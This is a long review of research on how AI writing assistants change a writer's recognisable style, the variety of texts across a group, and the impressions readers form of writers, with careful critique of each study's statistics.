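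In the second controlled experiment, the researchers tested whether software could still infer a writer's traits after AI rewriting. The six-point fall in accuracy that Nature Asia reported comes from this experiment. The researchers used texts by people whose traits they knew from questionnaires or public records: congressional speeches for age, gender and party, student essays for personality, reactions to news stories for empathy, and Facebook posts for moral values. They trained classifiers on original texts, then tested them on a separate set of originals and on AI rewrites of that set.

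The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall with equal weight. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows what share of their advantage over random guessing the classifiers lost.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
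| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Six points is a substantial drop for classifiers that were never very good. For most traits, rewriting removed between a third and a half of what they could detect, and for age it removed nearly everything. The true losses may be slightly smaller, because Sourati and colleagues kept only the classifiers that beat guessing on the original texts, and some of those probably did so partly by luck, a small case of regressional Goodhart.

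The mistakes followed a pattern. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often labelled speakers as Democrats, older and male, and rated writers as more agreeable, less extraverted and, on most measures, less empathetic. Sourati and colleagues interpret this as the models making everyone's writing resemble that of a particular kind of author. Alternatively, a classifier trained only on human prose may default to one label when a text is unfamiliar. Retraining would help to separate the two explanations. Chen and Chen retrained their programs on polished messages and recovered only part of the lost signal, so both explanations may be partly right.

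Psychologists have linked many kinds of words to traits, and the third test checked which of these links survived in the rewrites. Women in Congress used more negative-emotion words than men, but the difference shrank from 0.25 standard deviations in the original speeches to 0.09 in the rewrites. The link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words survived, with a correlation of 0.19 before and 0.20 after. So did the link between valuing purity and using religious words.

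Some of the links the study counts as lost had barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and the one between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Both stopped being statistically significant, but they were tiny to begin with, and the drops could easily be chance. The classifier results are therefore stronger evidence of lost cues than the vanished correlations. Neither test shows that a reader would notice, because few people could guess a stranger's extraversion from pronouns when the correlation is about 0.06.

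### Recognition by people who know the writer

The IER measures whether software can identify a writer, which Malik and Awan distinguish from recognition by readers familiar with the writer. Few studies have tested how well people recognise writers, even from unedited text. *Recognizability of Individual Creative Style Within and Across Domains* (2010), a study of only eight creative-writing students, found that they correctly matched unfamiliar passages to classmates 27 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance, and to famous writers 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent. *The Recognizability of Individual Creative Styles Within and Across Domains* (2013) again found that writing students identified both famous writers and classmates more often than chance.

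On these figures, people recognise style, but much less reliably than LUAR does with 60 posts to learn from. Editing could therefore remove habits that LUAR relies on but no friend had ever noticed. Conversely, a friend would know who sent the cover-letter version of the boat message because she has heard about the boat, but might still find it strange that it no longer sounded like its sender. Attribution software would count the correct identification as a success and could not detect that the message seemed strange to her. A high IER is a good reason for a designer to ask readers and writers what has changed, but it can't replace their answers.

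### Writers who would rather not be recognised

Some writers would welcome becoming harder to recognise. Desai and colleagues point to whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse, whose safety can depend on anonymity, and to academic reviewers, who could face retaliation from researchers whose papers they rejected. Sourati and colleagues note that weaker clues to personal traits also make surveillance and discrimination harder. An assistant that preserved every habit of these writers would harm them.

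Ordinary polishing is not designed to hide who wrote a text. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes authorship obfuscation, which rewrites a text to make its author harder to identify, from ordinary paraphrasing, which may leave the style intact. Even deliberate obfuscation gives limited protection against the newest models, because they also use the text's subject matter and information they already have about the writer. Without a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 percent of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference.

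Desai and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. On a smaller set of private reviews, two models' success rates at identifying the author fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent. On Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 16.8 to 10.4 percent, but on research papers it fell only from 34.7 to 31.4 percent. Writers the models knew well remained easier to identify than others after rewriting. Of 34 stories by writers Opus rated as very familiar, it identified the writer of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

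These percentages aren't comparable with LUAR's, because LUAR chose from a short list and the newer models could have named anyone. But they show that a writer can lose much of her style without becoming anonymous. For example, a polished complaint about an employer may no longer sound like the woman who wrote it, but it could still identify her if it describes a meeting that only four people attended.

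Malik and Awan suggest giving users a "fingerprint budget", a setting for how much of their style to keep. This would suit both the friend with the boat and the whistleblower better than a fixed rule, as long as the low setting did not promise anonymity. The high setting has a different weakness, because software can mistake an imitation for the real writer. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. For 74 of the 166 accounts it was most familiar with, the model later attributed at least one of the comments to that user. An assistant tuned to pass an attribution test could learn to add a writer's most recognisable habits to sentences she would not have written.

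## Experiments with writers on voice, satisfaction, creativity and culture

Researchers who run experiments can ask writers whether they miss the habits that an edit removed, which attribution software can't show. They can also decide at random who gets an assistant, so that differences between the groups come from the assistant and not from the kind of people who choose to use one. Most of these experiments test a model that supplies ideas, sentences or whole drafts, which is more extensive help than correcting a finished text.

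### Less in their own voice, but just as satisfied

Besides comparing AI and human revisions of student essays, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a trial with 100 native English speakers in the United States. Each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without AI. Afterwards, the writers rated their agreement with statements such as "I felt the essay was written in my voice".

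The researchers classed 28 of the 55 people with the model as light users. These 28 reported that the model had generated less than 40 percent of their text, and their chat records supported this. Twelve of them refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 people with the model relied on it heavily.

Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice, and somewhat less creative, than the control group rated theirs. The published test results imply effect sizes of about 1.4 for voice and 0.5 for creativity. Yet the two groups reported similar satisfaction with their essays and similar struggle in writing them. A company that surveyed only satisfaction would have missed the very large loss of voice, which one extra question revealed.

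Satisfaction may still have differed between the groups, which were so small that a statistical test would miss a medium-sized difference about half the time. But the test would almost certainly have detected a fall as large as the one in voice. The stakes were also low. The writers earned eight dollars for an essay that nobody they knew would read, so "satisfied" may have meant little more than "finished". People can also like a text that misrepresents them. The UK participants' enthusiasm, for example, dropped when an assistant became less distorting.

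GPT-4o sorted all the essays into those that answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral, and the neutral share was 69 percent higher among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so if 30 percent of the control essays were neutral, for example, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would be. The heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

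Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that these essays failed to convey their writers' opinions. They may be right, but the opening questionnaire covered AI and writing habits, not views on money, so the trial can't show how many neutral essays replaced a firm opinion.

### What the researchers randomised

The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but writers chose how heavily to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group is not randomised. Writers with no strong view about money might be more willing to let the model write the essay and also more likely to end up with a neutral one.

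The sorting also relied partly on the writers' own estimates of how much text the model had generated, which they gave in the same closing questionnaire as their ratings of voice. A writer who has just reported that the model wrote 80 percent of her essay is unlikely to say that it sounds like her, so the two answers partly reflect the same belief.

Still, the writers' choices about how much to use AI are unlikely to explain the whole difference in voice. Light users and the control group gave similar ratings. If heavy users were simply people who never feel that their essays sound like them, light users should have given much higher ratings than the control group, because random assignment should have put a similar share of such people in the control group. Unless light use also reduced the sense of voice, heavy use itself probably caused much of the loss.

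The fully randomised comparison is between all 55 people who were offered the model and all 45 who weren't. If light users matched the control group, the average loss of voice across the 55 would be about half the loss among heavy users. That smaller figure is a better estimate of the effect when a company adds an assistant to a product and lets people decide how much to use it.

### Editing a model's draft to sound like oneself

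A writer who wants the convenience of a model but also their own voice might let the model write the first draft and then edit it. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested this approach with 81 people and texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each participant chose six of eight kinds of text. They wrote some alone from their own notes. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their notes into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes. The researchers could then compare each person's edited texts with their unaided ones.

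They measured style with LUAR, the style embedding that Malik and Awan used for attribution, and asked the writers how well each text captured their style.

| What the researchers compared | Effect size (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's unaided texts, after editing versus before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to the model's texts, after editing versus before | −0.41 |
| After editing, similarity to the writer's unaided texts versus the model's texts | −1.43 |
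| Similarity between different people's texts, edited versus unaided | 1.42 |
| The writer's own rating of style, edited versus unaided | 0.01 |

Editing moved the drafts away from the model's style and towards the writer's, but the drafts remained much closer to the model's. Each text moved more towards its own writer's style than towards other participants' styles. But an edited text was typically more like other people's edited texts than like what its own writer wrote unaided.

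Participants' tastes varied in their edits. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another changed "assistance" to "help". Somebody cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". But other participants added stock phrases, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives", so an assistant that removed every cliché would have removed wording they wanted. Some edits introduced unusual punctuation or possible typos that a grammar checker might flag, but these changes brought the texts closer to the writers' own style.

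The writers judged that their edited texts represented their style just as well as the ones they had written alone. This finding is firmer than the satisfaction result in the essay trial because the estimate rules out a difference of more than about 0.2 in either direction. For future personal texts, 58 writers preferred to edit a model's draft, 20 preferred to write alone, and three preferred to use the draft unedited.

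### Whether the writers or the measure missed something

One explanation is that the writers overlooked what they had lost. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may know a few famous signs of AI writing, such as "delve" and the em dash, and remove those but leave less obvious ones. They may also decide that the draft is close enough to what they would have written. Editing a text might also make it feel like one's own, whatever its style.

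The other explanation is that LUAR measures habits the writers don't care about. The writers' ratings and LUAR's scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. LUAR also had just two unaided texts to represent each person's style, and these were different kinds of text from the edited ones. For example, it might compare someone's edited wedding vows with an apology and a condolence letter she wrote unaided. The vows could look different even if she had written them alone too, because people write differently on such occasions.

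The difference in occasion matters less for the gain of 0.55, which compares the draft and the edited version with the same unaided texts. The figure of −1.43 is more doubtful, because it depends on how closely the edited text resembles writing done for another purpose.

The writers did notice differences in style. They rated their edited texts as closer to their own style than the original drafts, with an effect size of 0.56, about the same as the change LUAR measured. They may have exaggerated the improvement, since they rated the draft and their own edit together. But the heavy users in the essay trial also noticed a loss of voice. People may notice when a model has written most of a text but stop noticing once they have partly rewritten it.

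The right design depends on which explanation is correct. An assistant could point out the model's remaining habits if writers overlook them, but this would be a nuisance if writers have noticed the habits and don't mind them, and Baumler and colleagues warn that it could impose somebody else's idea of how the writer sounds. It would help to ask writers again some weeks later, without reminding them which texts began as a model's draft, and to ask people who know them. It would also help to study writing for real occasions, since the participants invented details for texts that nobody would receive, and somebody preparing her real vows might edit for much longer than two minutes.

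### Suggestions that suit one culture better than another

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether an AI assistant erodes the part of a person's style that is shared with other people from the same place. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote about a favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing Tab. Common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

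Indian writers accepted 25 percent of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19 percent for Americans. The model's text made up 53 percent of the Indian essays and 42 percent of the American ones. The assistant served the Indian writers better if judged by acceptance rate, although many of its suggestions reflected a culture other than their own.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that Indian writers benefited less than Americans, but their evidence is weak. Suggestions cut writing time by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans, and the difference was not significant. They then divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians scored lower, but accepting more suggestions automatically lowers the score.

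They also found that Indians modified an accepted suggestion in 63.5 percent of tasks, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. This gap could easily be chance, because it was smaller than the typical variation between the 100 resampled versions of the data they tested it on. They report it as highly significant, but almost any gap looks significant with enough resamples.

The evidence for a change in style is better. The researchers used embeddings to compare Indian and American essays on the same subject. Average similarity was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both used suggestions, an effect size of 0.44. To find out which group's style had changed, they compared assisted essays from each country with unaided essays from the other. Suggestions brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American ones, and American essays 0.12 closer to unaided Indian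 ones. This fits a shift towards American writing, but the difference between the two figures is small. The researchers also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent in their significance tests, although only 118 people wrote the essays.

A program that guessed the writer's country gave more direct evidence. It was right for 90.6 percent of the unaided essays and 83.5 percent of the assisted ones. For the leave emails, which gave people little reason to mention national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83 percent without assistance to 60 percent with it. Always answering "India" would have been right for about 55 percent of the assisted emails. So the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as which foods and festivals they named. But the study collected only 118 emails, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

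Correcting errors probably doesn't explain the convergence. LanguageTool found fewer grammar errors in the assisted essays from both countries, but the reduction was about the same size for each country and wasn't statistically significant for the Indian writers. The Indian writers' vocabulary did become more diverse, matching the Americans'.

None of these measurements shows whether the Indian writers minded. A writer might welcome American phrasing in an application to an American company but find it out of place in a message to her grandmother.

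### Better stories that resemble one another

Some losses show up only when texts are read together. Suppose ten wedding guests each ask an assistant for help with a toast, and it suggests to all of them that marriage is like a voyage. Each toast may be better than the guest would have written alone, but the couple will hear the same comparison in all ten.

Individual quality is how good each text is by itself, and collective variety is how much the texts in a set differ from one another. A rater who hears only one of ten toasts can judge its quality but can't tell how much it differs from the other nine. Ratings of individual texts can therefore rise while variety across the set falls.

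In an early and much-cited experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories suitable for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five such ideas. 600 readers then rated six stories each without knowing which writers had been offered help.

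Stories by people offered five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness than unaided stories. The gains for people offered one idea were 5.4 and 3.7 percent. Usefulness combined suitability for the audience with the chance of becoming a published book. Most of the benefit went to less creative writers, and the most creative gained little. The study measured writers' creativity with a test in which people name ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

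But the stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, the average story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. The unaided stories' scores covered a range of 8.1 points, so each increase is roughly a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using the model while the writers as a group produce a narrower set of stories.

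In this experiment the model supplied ideas and people wrote the stories, so stories can become more alike even when an assistant doesn't edit the text. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the groups, so those ratings showed neither the improvement that readers saw nor the loss of variety.

### Two models with the same acceptance rate

The effect on variety depends on how developers trained the model. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone. For another third, they could request suggestions from GPT-3, a base model, and for the rest, from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further using human feedback.

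The writers seemed to find the two models equally useful. They accepted 71 percent of GPT-3's suggestions and 70 percent of InstructGPT's, and each model supplied about a third of the final text. But only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between essays on a topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of main points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
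| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The share of distinct points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same. The table uses one of the four settings that Padmakumar and He tried, and InstructGPT had the lowest share in all four. The text that people typed themselves did not become less varied, so the sameness came mainly from InstructGPT's contributions. The models had similar acceptance rates, so a company using that measure to choose between them would have had no reason to prefer either.

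The result fits the idea that human raters favour familiar wording, but it can't show how much of the effect came from the raters, because InstructGPT had also been trained to imitate example answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that imitation training reduced the variety of Olmo 3's output more than preference training did. The differences are modest, and both models in the experiment are long out of date.

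### Replications and mixed results

The loss of variety has held up better than the gain in quality. *Epitome* (2025), a paper about a platform for social-science experiments, describes a Chinese-language repeat of Doshi and Hauser's study. AI ideas again made individual stories more creative, especially for people who started with lower creativity, and the assisted stories were 9 to 11 percent more similar to one another.

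*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled results from 28 studies published up to May 2025. Across 21 comparisons, people working with AI produced slightly more creative work than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.27. Leaving out certain studies made this average statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect also varied widely by task. People with AI did clearly better at inventing products (0.74), but for creative writing the estimate was 0.05, with a plausible range from −0.41 to 0.51. People without specialist backgrounds gained 0.65, while academic and business participants showed no measurable gain. The improvement Doshi and Hauser found in short stories may therefore not extend to other kinds of writing or to more skilled writers.

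For variety, the pooled effect was −0.86, which is large. It remained negative whichever result Holzner and colleagues removed, so its direction is fairly secure. Its size is uncertain, because it shrank to −0.66 without the most extreme result and rests on only six results from four studies. One of the four compared people's stories with stories that language models wrote alone, so it provides little evidence about assisted writers.

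When people use AI to generate many ideas for the same product, the ideas can be extremely similar. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of an earlier brainstorming experiment, in which only 6 percent of the toy ideas produced with ChatGPT were distinct from all the others, compared with 100 percent of the human ideas. Toy design gave the most extreme result of the tasks, and editing finished essays is unlikely to produce a similar figure.

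*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) studied AI working alone, but it helps separate the effect of ideas from the effect of polish. Potential customers were seven times as likely to place an AI product idea in the top tenth as a human one, though the AI's ideas were again less varied. Having AI rephrase the human ideas in its own style made no meaningful difference to whether customers wanted to buy the product, so the AI's advantage came from its ideas. An assistant that only polishes wording may not bring the gains that these experiments report.

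*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that AI help improves each person's work and reduces effort, but variety across the group falls as more members adopt the AI. A trial with a few dozen early users could therefore miss a loss of variety that appears once nearly everyone has the product.

### When writers have a reason to be different

Participants in a paid experiment might accept a model's first suggestion to finish sooner. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether a reward for originality would change this. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote product pitches for a digital camera. The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and to earn a bonus for either originality or technical quality.

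Most people who had the model asked it for at least one complete draft, 91 percent in the story trial and 83 percent in the pitch trial. Those drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with somebody waking up. Few people submitted them unchanged. On the embedding measures, the first drafts were 43 percent more similar to one another than the final versions. But on 19 of the 28 embedding comparisons, the final versions were still significantly more alike than texts people wrote alone. The significance tests, unlike those of Agarwal and colleagues, accounted for each text appearing in many pairs.

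In the story trial, editing removed almost all the extra overlap in wording, but the stories were still more similar when compared using embeddings. The writers had changed the phrases but kept more of the structure and style, so a check for repeated phrases would have missed this similarity.

Among people with the model, those paid for originality wrote more varied pitches than those paid for technical quality, on six of seven embedding measures. In the smaller story trial, most differences were in the same direction, but none was significant. The more original texts scored somewhat lower on technical quality. They were also still less varied than texts by people working without the model, so paying for originality restored only part of the lost variety.

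Much of the recovery seems to have come from people's own edits. In the story trial, writers who kept little of the model's text were about as varied as those who had worked alone, while writers who kept a lot were clearly more alike. As in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial, writers chose for themselves how much to keep, so those who kept little may have had more distinctive ideas to begin with. People who kept more of the model's text also reported more experience with AI, so practice with these tools evidently doesn't teach people to sound different from one another.

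Which part of the work the person does also matters. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different person or AI agent doing each stage. In total, 333 people contributed to 427 stories. Readers rated stories from all-AI teams as more creative than those from all-human teams, but the AI teams' stories were less varied.

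The researchers then put one person into an otherwise all-AI team. When the person planned the story, variety increased, and the later AI stages did not erase the gain. The stories stayed as creative as the all-AI ones, and the planners still enjoyed the task. When the person revised the story instead, variety also increased but creativity fell. A person who only wrote the draft or reviewed it made much less difference. One reason may be that people tended to remove or transform parts of a story, while the AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on what was there.

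Planning without AI does not fully restore variety. Everyone in Jo and Raghavan's story trial had up to five minutes to plan without the model, and the assisted stories were still more alike than the unaided ones. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because they compared human planning with an all-AI team, while Jo and Raghavan compared assisted writers with people working alone. An assistant that only edits a finished draft should reduce variety less than one that supplies ideas or drafts, because the writer has already chosen the plan and the first wording. However, these experiments did not test an assistant limited to correcting errors.

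## Experiments with readers who do not know which text was edited

Writers can judge whether a text sounds like them, but they can't easily tell how it will sound to someone else. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment with vows and apology letters left out the eventual readers, who might notice traces of the model's style that the writers had missed. Blind ratings can show how readers respond. Researchers collect two versions of a text, one written with AI help and one without, and ask readers about each without revealing which is which.

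Hiding whether AI was used matters because people judge a writer differently when they know. The University of Michigan describes an experiment with personal messages in which readers who knew that AI had generated a message called the sender lazy or insincere. Readers who believed that a person had written the same text called the sender genuine and thoughtful, and readers who knew nothing about its authorship were just as positive. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) also suggests that describing a text as entirely human-written can raise its author's standing. Blind ratings exclude these reactions to measure the effect of the wording, so they can't show how recipients react when they learn that AI was used.

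### Two paragraphs from the same writer

*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five linked studies of how AI help changes the impression a writer makes. These are the UK experiments on political opinions mentioned earlier.

In Study 1, 1,501 writers each gave their views on three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens." For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph. The writer could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which version they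 would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities, including the clarity of the text and the writer's apparent politics, personality, emotions, education and race. Each paragraph had about ten readers. For each opinion, Röttger and colleagues compared the writer's own paragraph with the AI's version, including any edits the writer had made to it. They left out the 16 percent of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would presumably not have sent the AI's version.

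### What readers inferred about the writers

The average rating shifted on all 29 qualities. These are nine of them, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| How the text or writer seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Optimistic | +9.5 |
| Relevant | +8.3 |
| Confident | +7.4 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.2 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.7 |

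The figures for informativeness, clarity and extremity come from the revised version of the paper, and the other six come from the first version. The first version gave 22.7 for informativeness, 9.0 for clarity and 4.3 for extremity. With nearly three million ratings, even the trivial 0.7-point fall in openness is statistically significant, so the sizes of the changes are more useful than the significance tests.

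Readers also guessed at the writers' backgrounds. When writers used AI, the odds of seeming more educated were 5.3 times higher, of seeming to have a higher income 4.4 times higher, and of seeming to be a native English speaker 4.1 times higher. Odds differ from probabilities. For example, if 30 percent of readers thought the writer of the unaided paragraph had a degree, odds 5.3 times higher would raise that share to about 69 percent.

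The writers also seemed more alike when they had AI assistance. On 22 of the 29 qualities, ratings varied significantly less across the AI-assisted paragraphs than across the unaided ones. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings, for example, fell from 24.1 to 20.5. The narrowing that Sourati and colleagues measured in texts therefore extends to readers' impressions of the writers.

To test whether AI assistance made readers' impressions of writers less accurate or only different, Röttger and colleagues compared those impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions. They found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate, so "distortion" is a fair word for the overall pattern. Some individual paragraphs may still have represented their writers better, since somebody who writes hesitantly may hold a firm view that a model might express better than she did.

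### When the model starts from a finished paragraph

The figures above combine very different kinds of help. A model that received only a number had to invent every reason for the opinion, whereas one that received a full paragraph had the writer's reasons and wording to work from. The average change across the 20 qualities rated from 0 to 100, ignoring direction, shows the difference:

| What the model received | Average change |
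|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.2 |
| Bullet points | 9.8 |
| Full paragraph, to improve | 5.9 |
| Full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.5 |

The two lowest figures are the best guide to the effect of an editing assistant. They show that readers form a noticeably different impression even when the writer has supplied the whole text. They also include welcome changes, such as greater clarity, so they don't measure harm. Röttger and colleagues did not test a model that could only correct errors, which would presumably have changed impressions less.

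The average was almost the same for all three models, at 8.4 for Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek. In van Nuenen's stories, however, Gemini's stylistic changes were more than twice as large as GPT-5.4's. This contrast may be because the two studies used different models and kinds of text, but readers may also get a similar impression from quite different amounts of rewording.

### Choosing a text despite its side effects

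Writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 63 percent of cases and their own in 16 percent, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraphs, so the AI's version saved them no work. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's version said it was because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. Writers edited the AI's text in only 23 percent of cases, and most of the edits were small.

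Yet the same writers objected to several of the changes that readers perceived. They rated their agreement with statements such as being "okay with" AI making their writing seem clearer, where 50 meant ambivalent. Average agreement was 80.8 for seeming clearer and 72.5 for seeming more informative, but only 35.0 for seeming more politically extreme. Writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent emotions or background.

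The changes that writers found most acceptable tended to be the largest (a correlation of 0.67). Röttger and colleagues suggest that this comes from preference training, because raters may favour answers that seem well informed, confident and upbeat. The pattern fits that explanation, but the experiments did not compare models with and without such training.

The low rate of editing may be partly due to polish. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers revised scientific abstracts without knowing who or what had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-generated abstracts than in the human ones, and rated the AI-generated abstracts more readable, with an average score of 73 compared with 68. Text that looks finished seems to get fewer edits, even from people who have no reason to defer to a machine.

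Study 2 tested whether warning 669 new writers about the side effects would change their choices, as it should if writers simply didn't know about them. Before editing and again before choosing, some writers saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. Others saw a message about the gains in clarity and relevance, or about all four effects, and a control group saw no message. None of the messages reliably changed how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. Writers in the control group edited it 23.1 percent of the time and preferred it 57.8 percent of the time. Each message went to only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but it would have detected a large one.

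### Selecting the paragraph closest to the writer's stance

In Study 3, Röttger and colleagues tried to change the model's output instead of the writer's behaviour. They targeted apparent extremity, one of the more pronounced effects and one that writers particularly disliked. Each of the 769 writers received three AI paragraphs on different propositions. All three were generated from bullet points, because the first study had found the strongest effect there. One paragraph came from an ordinary model, one from a model with extra instructions, and one from a system that generated several candidates and chose one. A panel of 2,543 readers rated the paragraphs.

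The extra instructions were 113 words long. They explained that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and told the model to preserve the writer's stance. Apparent extremity rose by 6.2 points with these instructions and 7.4 points without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The selection system, which the researchers call reranking, worked as follows.

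1. Using readers' ratings from Study 1, the researchers trained a reward model to predict what stance readers would see in an AI paragraph, from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly for it).
2. They trained another reward model to predict, from the writer's bullet points alone, what stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. This prediction became the target.
3. For each new set of bullet points, the assistant generated two batches of five candidate paragraphs. It used the method that Zhang and colleagues had proposed for getting more varied answers.
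4. The system measured how far each candidate's predicted stance was from the neutral midpoint of 50, and compared this with the target's distance.
5. It multiplied the gap by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme than the target and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, then chose the candidate with the smallest result. The weights reflect how many writers in Study 1 had objected to each kind of change.

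Suppose the target is 70, which is 20 points from neutral. A candidate at 76 is 6 points too extreme and gets a penalty of about 4.1. A candidate at 62 is 8 points too moderate but gets a penalty of 3.6, so the system chooses it even though the candidate at 76 is closer to the target. The calculation also does not account for which side a paragraph is on. A candidate at 30 would count as a perfect match for a target of 70, so the system relies on the assistant to follow the bullet points and argue for the right side.

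The predictions were rough, with average errors (6.2 points for the AI paragraphs and 9.3 for the writers' own) about as large as the distortion the system was meant to remove. Even so, selection cut the increase in apparent extremity by 54.6 percent, from 7.4 points to 3.4. New ratings from readers confirmed this, so the improvement was not limited to the scores from the system's own reward models. A designer can therefore reduce a distortion substantially without retraining the language model that writes the text.

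### Why the repair made the text less appealing

But writers liked the reranked text less. They preferred the ordinary model's paragraph to their own in 58.9 percent of cases, and the reranked paragraph to their own in 48.8 percent.

Reranking also reduced changes that writers wanted. The AI's boost to apparent confidence was 27.3 percent smaller than with the ordinary model, its boost to clarity 26.9 percent smaller, and its boost to apparent knowledge 16.7 percent smaller. Readers tended to see writers who seemed further from neutral as more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). The more strongly a quality was correlated with this extremity, the more its boost shrank.

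An invented example shows why. "The council should close this street to cars" sounds confident, clear and fairly extreme. "I would probably lean towards closing this street to cars, at least at weekends" is more moderate, but a system that selects it for that reason also selects writing that is less confident and takes longer to reach the point.

Röttger and colleagues doubt that developers will have much incentive to build more faithful assistants unless somebody resolves this conflict. But their experiment doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable. The selection system scored candidates only on stance, so it could choose a vague paragraph over a clear one that was equally moderate. A system that also scored clarity might keep more of what writers like. Confidence would be harder to keep, because words that make a claim less extreme often also make it sound less certain.

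### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. Both used pairs of paragraphs from Study 1 in which the AI had worked from bullet points, excluding pairs where the writer preferred their own version. The researchers selected the 200 pairs whose ratings differed most between versions and the 200 whose ratings differed least.

In Study 4, 802 readers played a game in which they had 20p for each of four paragraphs and could give any part of it to the author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times that amount and decide how much to give back, so giving more was a sign of trust. Readers gave more to AI-assisted writers, which Röttger and colleagues call the "AI trust advantage". The game can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because the researchers paid back a fixed one and a half times whatever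 readers had given instead of letting the authors decide.

Study 5 tested whether AI assistance made paragraphs more persuasive. Nearly 8,000 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Each did this for two unaided paragraphs and two AI-assisted ones. Each also did it with an irrelevant text, on a subject such as coral reefs, to show how much opinions changed without a relevant paragraph. The AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive than the unaided ones.
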